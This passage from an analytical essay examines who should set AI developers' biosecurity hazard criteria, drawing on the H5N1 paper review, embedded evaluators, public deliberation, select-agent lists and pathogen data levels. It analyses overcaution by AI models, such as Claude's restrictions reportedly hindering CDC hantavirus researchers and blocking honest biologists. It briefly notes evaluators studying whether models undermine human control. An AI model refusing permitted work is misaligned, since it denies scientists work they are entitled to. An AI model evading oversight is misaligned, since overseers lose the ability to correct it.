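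Open-weight models therefore weaken the charge of domination considerably for ordinary questions, but much less for the most advanced work. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 offered biological capabilities available nowhere else. If that was true, an honest vaccine designer who was denied them had no substitute.

The cut-off for blocking can stay about the same even when attackers can switch models too, so their switching is not necessarily a reason for companies to loosen their rules. Suppose again that *B* is 100 and *H* is 1,000,000, so that the cut-off is about one in ten thousand. If nine in ten blocked people, honest or not, get the same answer from an open-weight model, the average loss from blocking an honest person falls to 10, and the average harm prevented by blocking a dangerous one falls to 100,000. The cut-off is then 10/100,010, which is still about one in ten thousand,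 but both the burden on science and the gain in safety have shrunk to a tenth of what they were.

The cut-off changes only if one group can switch more easily than the other. If nine in ten attackers can switch but only half of honest scientists can, *B* falls to 50 and *H* to 100,000. The cut-off rises to about one in two thousand, so the company should tolerate five times as much risk. If honest scientists can switch more easily, the company should be stricter. A state weapons programme can run its own models and ignore a university's rules on foreign software, while a hospital researcher may have to follow such rules. A lone novice might find switching harder than either. Nobody has measured how easily each group can switch, although this affects the cut-off more than the existence of open-weight models does.

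Even when the cut-off stays the same, a block that does a tenth as much good may not justify its fixed burdens, such as employing staff to maintain the classifier and losing some scientists' trust. Anthropic made a version of this argument against the government in June, when it objected that the capability behind the suspension was "widely available from other models". The company would find it hard to reject the same argument from a biologist whose blocked question Kimi or DeepSeek answers correctly.

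Anthropic's own research reveals a further weakness in the safety case. Anthropic says China's Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July and used the answers to train its Qwen models. It also found that this kind of training, called distillation, can help a model achieve dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. If so, blocking biology questions does little to stop rivals from acquiring those capabilities as long as Claude keeps answering other questions.

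## Expert panels and public deliberation

The people who write a company's hazard criteria may know little about diseases they rarely see, and their employer may benefit from the criteria they choose. An obvious remedy is to consult outsiders. Daniels and Sabin's condition of relevant reasons also seems to call for independent experts, but the value of consulting them depends on how well they judge dangerous knowledge. One of the best-documented attempts to have experts make such judgments concerned two papers on bird flu.

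### Two papers on bird flu

In the autumn of 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Both had altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

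The editors of *Science* and *Nature* asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, to review the two papers. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting seats on the board, for people from fields such as microbiology, plant health, law enforcement and scientific publishing. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to print the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse.

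The board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with the board's advice, and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the papers in Geneva, where Fouchier and Kawaoka clarified their results. The meeting ended with a letter from 22 scientists and health officials from 11 nations, who wanted the papers published in full (*One Study, Two Paths*). Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

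The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members questioned the two scientists, heard from flu experts, journal editors and security specialists, and were due to receive a classified briefing. They unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

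The NIH accepted this advice in April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the Dutch government was meanwhile using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why the board changed its mind

New evidence explains part of the reversal. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) says the majority thought the mutations in the revised papers did not appear to make a virus both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. The majority also cited unpublished data from the field, which suggested that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains in animals. In terms of the cut-off formula, the majority had lowered its estimate of the harm *H* and raised its estimate of the lost benefit *B*.

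The six dissenters read the same revised paper and came to the opposite conclusion about the virus. They thought that Fouchier's mutations did make it airborne and that it seemed as harmful as the strain it came from. They also expected little benefit soon, because surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. Even with access to the authors, the 18 specialists disagreed about what the virus could do, though the split vote perhaps partly reflected different attitudes to risk as well.

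Experts outside the board disagreed about another part of *H*. By January 2012, 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed H5N1 had died (59%). *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the virologist Peter Palese thought this rate far too high, because mild cases never reach a hospital and go uncounted, while other specialists defended a rate between 30% and 80%. If nine mild cases had gone unnoticed for every confirmed one, the true rate would have been about 6%, and an outbreak would have been expected to cause a tenth as many deaths.

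The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and would cooperate less on flu. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*. Members had found that they "couldn't make redaction work", because no good international system existed for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. In December the board had wanted to share the details with health officials but not the public. By March it had to either publish them in full or withhold them from almost everyone.

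An AI company can use trusted access to give a virologist an answer that it withholds from the public. The board had no such option, though all 18 voting members agreed that one was badly needed. With it, the board might have kept to its first recommendation, so its reversal is not a general argument for openness.

Interested parties also had a part in the deliberations. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and the expert boards in Geneva and Washington both heard from them directly. The US government decided when the NSABB would meet and what it would consider. In a letter to the NIH that soon leaked, Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed the outcome, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. His complaint doesn't show that the majority was wrong. But if three of the twelve members in the majority had voted the other way, the board would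 have been tied, so the choice of members and witnesses could easily have decided the outcome.

The board deserves credit for making such criticism possible by publishing both its own reasons and the minority's. Readers can see which claim about the virus the two sides disagreed on.

### Who checks AI developers

AI companies' arrangements with outsiders mostly fall short of this. The weakest case is the unnamed experts who commented on Fable 5's biology rules, since the public can't tell whether Anthropic took their advice.

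A more ambitious arrangement began on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe models during training.

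Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Third-tier evaluators also get access like an employee's. The only one so far is METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and has six people inside the company. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

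SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its subject is the closest of any evaluator's to the hazard criteria, but it is in the first tier, which has the least freedom to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce, another research group, has a six-week pilot. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and can often approve the members of evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In *OpenAI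 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks OpenAI picked credible partners but gave them less access than Altman had promised.

He also quotes Apollo's terms, which are better than this criticism might suggest. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but can't demand them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

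The table compares these arrangements with the NSABB.

| Panel or evaluator | Who appoints it | Who pays | Is the advice published? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB, 2012 | US government | US government | Yes, with the minority's reasons | No, but the NIH accepted it |
| Advisers on Fable 5's biology rules | Anthropic | Unclear | No | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | With Anthropic's approval | No |
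| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited rights than METR's | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, under Anthropic's September plan | Yes, with narrow redactions | No |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Reports planned, with possible redactions | No |

In every row except the first, the company under review chose its reviewer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. The comparison's biggest flaw is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

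Evaluators' financial ties to developers raise similar doubts, most clearly in the case of Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already had a joint business group. When they set up the group, Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership on 18 September, the same day that more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter under which evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

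A non-profit with its own donors avoids this problem. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing a company's goodwill. But donors have views too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum depend on money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors worry about AI catastrophes, and that staff move between these groups and AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the Forum's conflict-of-interest rules overlook recent employment and pending job offers.

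Bak-Coleman worries that such evaluators will be too lenient with the companies, but in biology they could also be too strict. A reviewer whose donors fear catastrophe above all may set *H* too high, and a company that wants to look careful would have little reason to object. Neither would then represent the interests of the blocked toxicologist.

Outside review can change what a company publishes even when it isn't binding. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automating AI research. In its updated review, METR anticipated how Anthropic would revise the public version. METR published both versions of its review and explained how they differed. A biologist could learn a lot from a similar exchange about the rules for toxicology.

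No such exchange has been announced. OpenAI's four assessors will study whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice, and SecureBio is reviewing a risk assessment. Neither task requires anyone to decide which biology questions a model should answer.

### What experts can't settle

A panel on hazard criteria could be asked how dangerous an item of knowledge is, or how much danger people should accept in return for its benefits. Expertise helps with the first question. A virologist knows better than a lawyer whether a protocol would work, and a specialist in weapons programmes knows where past programmes stalled.

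The H5N1 vote shows that experts can be deeply divided about danger. With AI, they must also judge how much a model would help someone cause harm, and tests don't measure that reliably. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative beyond the test's specific settings.

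The second question is about values. Suppose a panel agrees that letting a model answer certain questions about growing viruses would add a one-in-a-million chance each year of an outbreak that kills a million people, or one expected death a year. The panel also agrees that the answers would speed up vaccine research enough to save five lives a year. Someone who counts expected deaths would let the model answer. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years might block the answers, and a virologist could not prove her wrong.

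The NSABB dealt with the scientific question and the value judgement together. Its stated standard favoured publication unless the information posed a significant near-term risk through direct misuse, or the risks were so great that "no amount of potential benefits can justify" them. Scientific expertise can establish whether a virus is airborne, but not how great a risk must be before no benefit can outweigh it, and the board's members had no better claim to decide that than the people who would be infected.

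The two questions can't be fully separated. Steele argues that scientific advisers make value judgements, and this applies to the numbers in the vaccine example too. An expert who is unsure whether the figure is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand has to decide which error would be worse. The expert can at least report the whole range, explain what would move her estimate from one end to the other, and let someone else decide how cautious to be.

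### Asking the public

Some companies have tried asking ordinary people about values. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

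The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept those with broad support across opinion groups, and rewrote them as a constitution, a list of general principles for training the model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The publicly guided model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard social bias test, including age and disability. Anthropic decided how much of this research to apply to its commercial models, and later added a principle on disability rights from it to the constitution for Claude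 3.

The method would not transfer easily to hazard criteria. Polis is good at finding statements that most people support, and the researchers left out those that divided the participants. One divisive statement was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. Setting a limit on a model's biological knowledge requires the same kind of choice, between everyone's safety and one person's access to knowledge, so a process that keeps only points of agreement would tend to discard the most useful answers.

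In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. In 2024, it set up a team to build on what the grantees had learned.

One of these projects covered subjects fairly close to scientific knowledge. Konya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, asked members of the American public to develop guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Participants discussed each subject online, a language model turned points of agreement into draft rules, and experts and the public revised the drafts before a final vote. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. Support for the resulting guidelines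 ranged from 75% to 81%, and was at least 70% in every demographic group the team examined.

This suggests that cost is a poor reason to exclude the public. But accurate vaccine information is meant for everyone, while some accurate answers about dual-use knowledge may be too dangerous to give. Whether people would agree as readily about virology remains to be tested.

Opinion surveys offer less detail but reach more people. *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. A company can't claim a mandate from public distrust of government when people distrust companies about as much. Independent experts had more support, with about seven in ten Americans in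 a 2025 Gallup survey wanting them to test AI systems for safety.

Public trust in AI regulation varies with who does the regulating. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries and found that, in the median country, 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Closer US government involvement would therefore probably not make Anthropic's criteria more acceptable to many scientists abroad.

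None of these surveys included a question about who should decide what scientific knowledge a model may hold. Someone who wants independent experts to test AI for safety may not want them to decide how much virology a student can learn. Like any survey, these surveys bear only on sociological legitimacy.

A deliberative panel could make the harder question answerable by presenting the vaccine example with several numbers for each risk and asking participants where they would stop accepting it. Participants would need to hear from specialists who disagree, since a single expert could determine the result by choosing the estimates. They would also need to know how much a dangerous protocol might help and what would be lost by blocking it, but they wouldn't need to see the protocol itself.

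### What would make a panel legitimate

The most important choice in setting up a panel is who sits on it. The NSABB, an American board, advised on a paper from a Dutch laboratory, and the Geneva meeting, with people from 11 nations, reached a different conclusion. A panel on virology or toxicology would need biosecurity specialists, scientists who work in those fields, and doctors from countries where the relevant diseases are common. It would also need people who didn't write the tests. SecureBio helped write WMDP, decided which prompts belong in BioTIER's tiers, and now reviews Anthropic's assessment of biological risk. If its staff have misjudged a subject such as viral vectors, they are unlikely to discover this by checking a company's results against their own views.

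Working biologists have interests too. A virologist who wants fewer blocked questions may sincerely underestimate the danger of her own field, and Kawaoka and Fouchier had careers that depended on publishing. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave a panel that knows very little, so it makes more sense to disclose the interests and balance them. Financial ties to the company are different, because a panel can do without them. Members could serve fixed terms that the company can't cut short and agree not to work for it for some time afterwards, which would also address Bak-Coleman's example of an evaluator hoping for a job.

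A panel's published reasons are more useful when they include dissent. If the NSABB had announced only that it now favoured publication, readers would have taken this as the expert view, even though a third of the voting members thought the paper could help someone make a deadly airborne virus. A panel on hazard criteria could likewise report that it split 7 to 5 on a rule about toxins and explain whether the members disagreed about the chemistry or about how much risk to accept. More research might help resolve a disagreement about the chemistry, but if the members disagreed about the risk, the company should hear from non-experts before it treats the majority vote as decisive.

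The NSABB's advice worked without legal force because other institutions acted on it. The NIH had funded the research, and the independent editors of *Nature* and *Science* decided what to print. An AI company decides alone whether to follow its advisers, and it may have commercial reasons not to. A purely advisory panel is therefore likely to achieve less at Anthropic or OpenAI than the NSABB did with the two journals.

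If a panel had the final word on everything, a company might have to wait weeks for a vote before it could block a dangerous answer. That would be irresponsible if the company had just discovered that its model could explain a new way to make a virus more dangerous. The company could instead keep the power to block at once, with each block lapsing after, say, 60 days unless the panel renewed it. For permanent rules, the company could accept the panel's decisions on ordinary biology near the boundary, where the company's own claim to decide is weakest. On the most dangerous material, it could treat the panel's views as advice and publish its reasons whenever it rejected them. Companies can bind themselves in this way, as Meta has done by letting an outside board overrule it on individual posts.

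## Hazard lists set by public bodies

A government could write a hazard taxonomy and require every developer to apply it, instead of leaving a company to choose its own advisers. A hazard taxonomy is a list of topics, organisms or types of data, graded by how much they could help someone cause mass harm. Governments already keep lists of dangerous organisms, and experience with these lists shows the strengths and weaknesses of public criteria.

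### Two lists of dangerous organisms

A 2002 law requires the US health secretary to list the biological agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health. The Department of Agriculture keeps a parallel list for threats to animals and plants, and laboratories that work with anything on these Select Agents lists must register with the government. Under the law, the secretary must consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines exist. According to APHIS, the agriculture department's inspection service, reviewers also considered whether listing an agent would seriously hinder research on the disease it causes, so they weighed the lost benefit *B* in the cut-off formula as well as the harm *H*.

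The health department describes the latest revision of its list in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). In March 2020, the CDC asked the public what to change. Of 335 comments, 325 supported removing one or more species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. A committee of federal officials discussed the comments at seven meetings, and in January 2024 the department proposed a new list and invited more comments. Scientists, vets and livestock associations wrote that the controls were holding back tests and vaccines and discouraging people from entering the field. The government removed three *Brucella* species in December 2024.

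Officials also dropped some of their own proposals. They had planned to remove the bacteria that make botulinum toxin from the most strictly controlled tier but kept them there after the comment period, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024).

A scientist could read the proposed list, object to an entry and find a written response to the objections. No AI developer has done anything comparable with its hazard criteria. But the review of the list was slow, taking almost five years from the first request for comments until the changes took effect. The law requires a review at least every two years.

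The Australia Group, an informal association of 42 countries and the European Union, keeps the main international lists of controlled chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment. It began in 1985, after a United Nations investigation found that chemical weapons made with Western supplies had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. Members agree on the lists, and each then controls exports under its own law. In December 2024, for example, the US government carried out a decision by the group by adding controls on machines that make peptides (short chains of protein building blocks), according to *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

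All members must agree before the Australia Group changes a list. Brockmann (2025) explains in *The Australia Group at 40* that officials and technical experts discuss proposals in confidence, although the group publishes the lists and the factors it considers when adding an item. The group sometimes uses a silence procedure, in which a change passes if no member objects by a deadline. Many governments outside the group copy its lists, but they have no vote.

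### Why a list of organisms fits a language model badly

These lists mainly control physical items. For example, the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters that hold at least 20 litres, a volume an exporter can check. It also covers the technical information needed to make or use a listed item, but exempts basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain.

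That exemption matters for AI because much of what a developer filters out of training data is published science, which the Australia Group deliberately leaves uncontrolled. A developer could reply that a model does more than a library, because it finds, explains and combines material that a novice would never have put together. This may well be true, but the developer is then relying on its own estimate of how much the model adds, which the public list can't supply.

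Organism names are also a poor guide to which texts are dangerous. A filter that used the Select Agents list as its keywords would remove a harmless history of smallpox vaccination for naming the virus, but would keep a paper on a general method for engineering viruses if it named no listed organism.

Biosecurity specialists have similar complaints about the lists even for their original purpose. *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* describes lists of organisms as too specific and too ambiguous, because they rest on the assumption that an organism's classification shows what its genes do. AI makes this problem worse. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that people can now design genetic sequences that are on no list but could still make a pathogen more harmful.

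Public bodies could list dangerous functions instead of organisms, but *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-designed threats, reports that nobody has an unambiguous, workable definition of a "sequence of concern", and that governments can't write enforceable rules of this kind without one. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* adds that databases of genetic functions are small and expensive to build. If specialists can't yet define dangerous functions in DNA, which has a fixed alphabet, defining dangerous content in English prose will be harder.

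Regulators also differ on which genetic sequences from the same organism they control. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* compares three sets of US rules. Export rules cover any gene specific to a controlled virus. The Select Agents rules cover only viral genomes that could produce live virus by themselves, along with sequences for the active forms of listed toxins. The guidance for companies that make DNA covers sequences that match a regulated agent more closely than anything else. A single gene from a listed virus could therefore be subject to export controls even though a laboratory could keep it without registering. A developer told to "follow the government's list" would still have to choose among these rules.

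The danger of a piece of knowledge also depends on what else its user can do. Chan and colleagues rate AI protein design as a moderate risk in general but a leading concern when the user can also get DNA made, and they conclude that a capability's risk tier depends on its context. Neither an organism list nor a training data filter can take that context into account.

The 2026 hantavirus outbreak suggests that the lists could still help developers identify restrictions to reconsider. In their last review, US officials considered four hantaviruses and decided not to add them to the Select Agents list. A little over a year later, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered CDC researchers during the outbreak. The decision to leave these viruses off the list would have been a good reason for Anthropic to review a block on them, although a list entry wouldn't have been enough to determine which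 questions were safe to answer.

### A nuclear classifier built with the government

Government specialists and a developer can also write criteria together, as the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic did for nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced the resulting classifier on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). It uses the agency's risk indicators to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

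Anthropic tested the classifier on made-up conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of those about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

The test found no false positives, but it may have included too few harmless prompts to show that the rate is low. If every error was a missed weapons conversation, the percentages imply that roughly 73% of the prompts were about weapons, so a set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no errors on those 80, the true false positive rate could be nearly 4%. That would be a serious problem on real traffic, where almost everyone who mentions nuclear physics is harmless.

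Real users triggered false alarms during a period of tension in the Middle East, when the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic recognised the mistake when a second system reviewed groups of flagged conversations together. The company was then running the classifier as an experiment on a portion of Claude's traffic, so the errors probably did users little harm. But they show that government specialists are no better than a company at foreseeing every harmless use of a word.

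The public hasn't seen the risk indicators. The NNSA wrote them to share with Anthropic's staff and kept other information classified. Anthropic withheld its users' conversations from the agency, so both sides relied on invented ones. A nuclear engineering student whose question is flagged can't find out which indicator she triggered or whether the government or the company is responsible for it.

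This arrangement gives nuclear criteria a better claim to legitimacy than Anthropic's biology criteria have. The NNSA is a public agency that has legal responsibility for nuclear weapons and answers to Congress. Its staff also know things about weapon design that outsiders don't, so its advice about *H* is hard to replace.

Biology lacks most of these advantages. Universities, hospitals and drug companies around the world produce the relevant knowledge and publish most of it, and no single agency knows where the dangerous parts are. Many more people also need it for legitimate work. A secret list might be tolerable for warhead design, which few people outside government have a good reason to study, but it would be much harder to defend for virology.

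### Five levels for pathogen data

In February 2026, a group of researchers called for public rules on the data used to train biology models. "Right now, there's no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks," Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, so some developers make their "best guess". *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026), which Pannu co-wrote, calls for a deliberative process to replace such decisions by individual developers. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), each with its own restrictions.

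| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
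| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users whose particular project has approval, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | As for BDL-3, after advance screening |

In a secure environment of this kind, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and only checked results leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. A virologist could therefore use restricted data without anyone deleting it, an advantage over filtering. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing it quickly can save lives.

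Under one proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would apply to companies as well as to scientists with government grants, and scientists could appeal.

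The proposal is well designed in many respects, but it leaves the hardest task, defining its levels precisely, for later. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policies as too vague because they ask scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Their own levels use the same phrase, covering data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model particular things. They recognise that the board would have to turn these descriptions into objective rules that name the virus families and the amounts of data. Until it does, two committees could easily put the same dataset in different levels.

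The science behind the levels is also preliminary. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model cannot predict dangerous traits without data on what viral genes do. They point out that some models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses function, and say they would have to revise the levels if this worked generally.

The proposal is also not fully independent of developers' existing choices. BDL-1 covers viruses that infect eukaryotes, the same group that the Arc Institute left out of Evo 2, and Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote both the proposal and the Evo 2 paper. The overlap is understandable, because Arc's results are among the few good pieces of evidence available. But a plant virologist who thought Arc's rule was too broad would find the same boundary in the public standard, though with managed access instead of complete exclusion. Five of the proposal's nine authors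 also disclose support from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, so Bak-Coleman's worry about AI evaluators applies here too.

According to the paper, researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed data controls in general. Axios writes that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, which suggests more specific support than the paper describes.

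Even if Congress adopted the whole plan, the plan would not settle which scientific knowledge Claude or ChatGPT may hold. It covers only newly created data, so decades of published virology would stay open, and Pannu told Axios that the concern isn't ordinary chatbots. For chatbots, the plan is more useful as a model of procedure. A public board could classify kinds of text in the same way and explicitly place most of biology in the unrestricted level.

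### From voluntary DNA screening towards law

Private companies that make DNA to order already use public hazard lists to screen orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, check orders against a shared database of regulated pathogens. According to *Safety by design*, a review of biosafety in synthetic genomics, the consortium built this database from the Select Agents list, the Australia Group's lists and other national lists. The companies didn't have to decide which organisms are dangerous, but they still had to decide what counts as a match.

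That second decision causes much of the trouble. The review describes a high rate of false positives, which means staff have to examine harmless orders by hand. Two companies can also reach different decisions about the same order. A public list therefore reduces a company's discretion but does not remove it. An AI developer that adopted such a list could expect the same result.

In June 2026, leaders of the AI industry signed an open letter asking Congress to require all makers of synthetic DNA to carry out screening and keep records of orders. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Executives of companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American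 Innovation. The foundation's scholars helped organise the letter. A US biotechnology commission's newsletter, NSCEB (2026), counts 69 signatories. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

The letter asks for a law on DNA orders, not on AI models. AI companies might prefer to see another industry regulated, but DNA makers had their own reasons to sign. A company that screens carefully loses business to one that doesn't, and a law would end that disadvantage.

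Compulsory screening would also weaken the case for strict hazard criteria in AI. Suppose again that *B* is 100 and *H* is 1,000,000, so a developer should block requests with more than about a one in ten thousand chance of being harmful. If screening would stop nine in ten of the attacks that a model's answers might assist, *H* falls to 100,000 and the cut-off rises tenfold, to about one in a thousand. This applies only to attacks that depend on ordered DNA, and nobody knows how many of those screening would stop. But AI executives who ask for the law should be prepared to say which of their own restrictions they would relax if it worked.

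### What the law already requires of developers

Existing AI laws mostly require developers to have criteria and disclose something about them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories must consider the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the code lists training data filters, refusals and staged access among the possible safeguards. But each company defines what levels of risk are unacceptable. It explains these levels to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

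California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. They must also follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which partly fills the enforcement gap left by voluntary publication. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

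The California law comes closest to setting the content of hazard criteria. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form outside an AI model. If developers applied that exclusion to their own blocks, their models would answer many of the questions that biologists are frustrated to see blocked. But the definition only determines which risks a developer's framework must address, so a company can still block a question whose answer is in any textbook. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and also lets developers choose which topics to block.

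Two public institutes have the expertise to go further. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute test models for dangerous capabilities, largely by agreement with developers. The UK institute also helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its staff know how filters work in practice. Neither institute was set up with the power to tell a company which papers to remove or which questions to answer. Their tests can inform a company's estimate of *H*, but the company still chooses the cut-off.

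None of these laws or institutes determines how much virology a model may hold. California partly meets Daniels and Sabin's enforcement condition, because it can punish a company for breaking its own rules but not for having bad rules.

### Objections to government criteria

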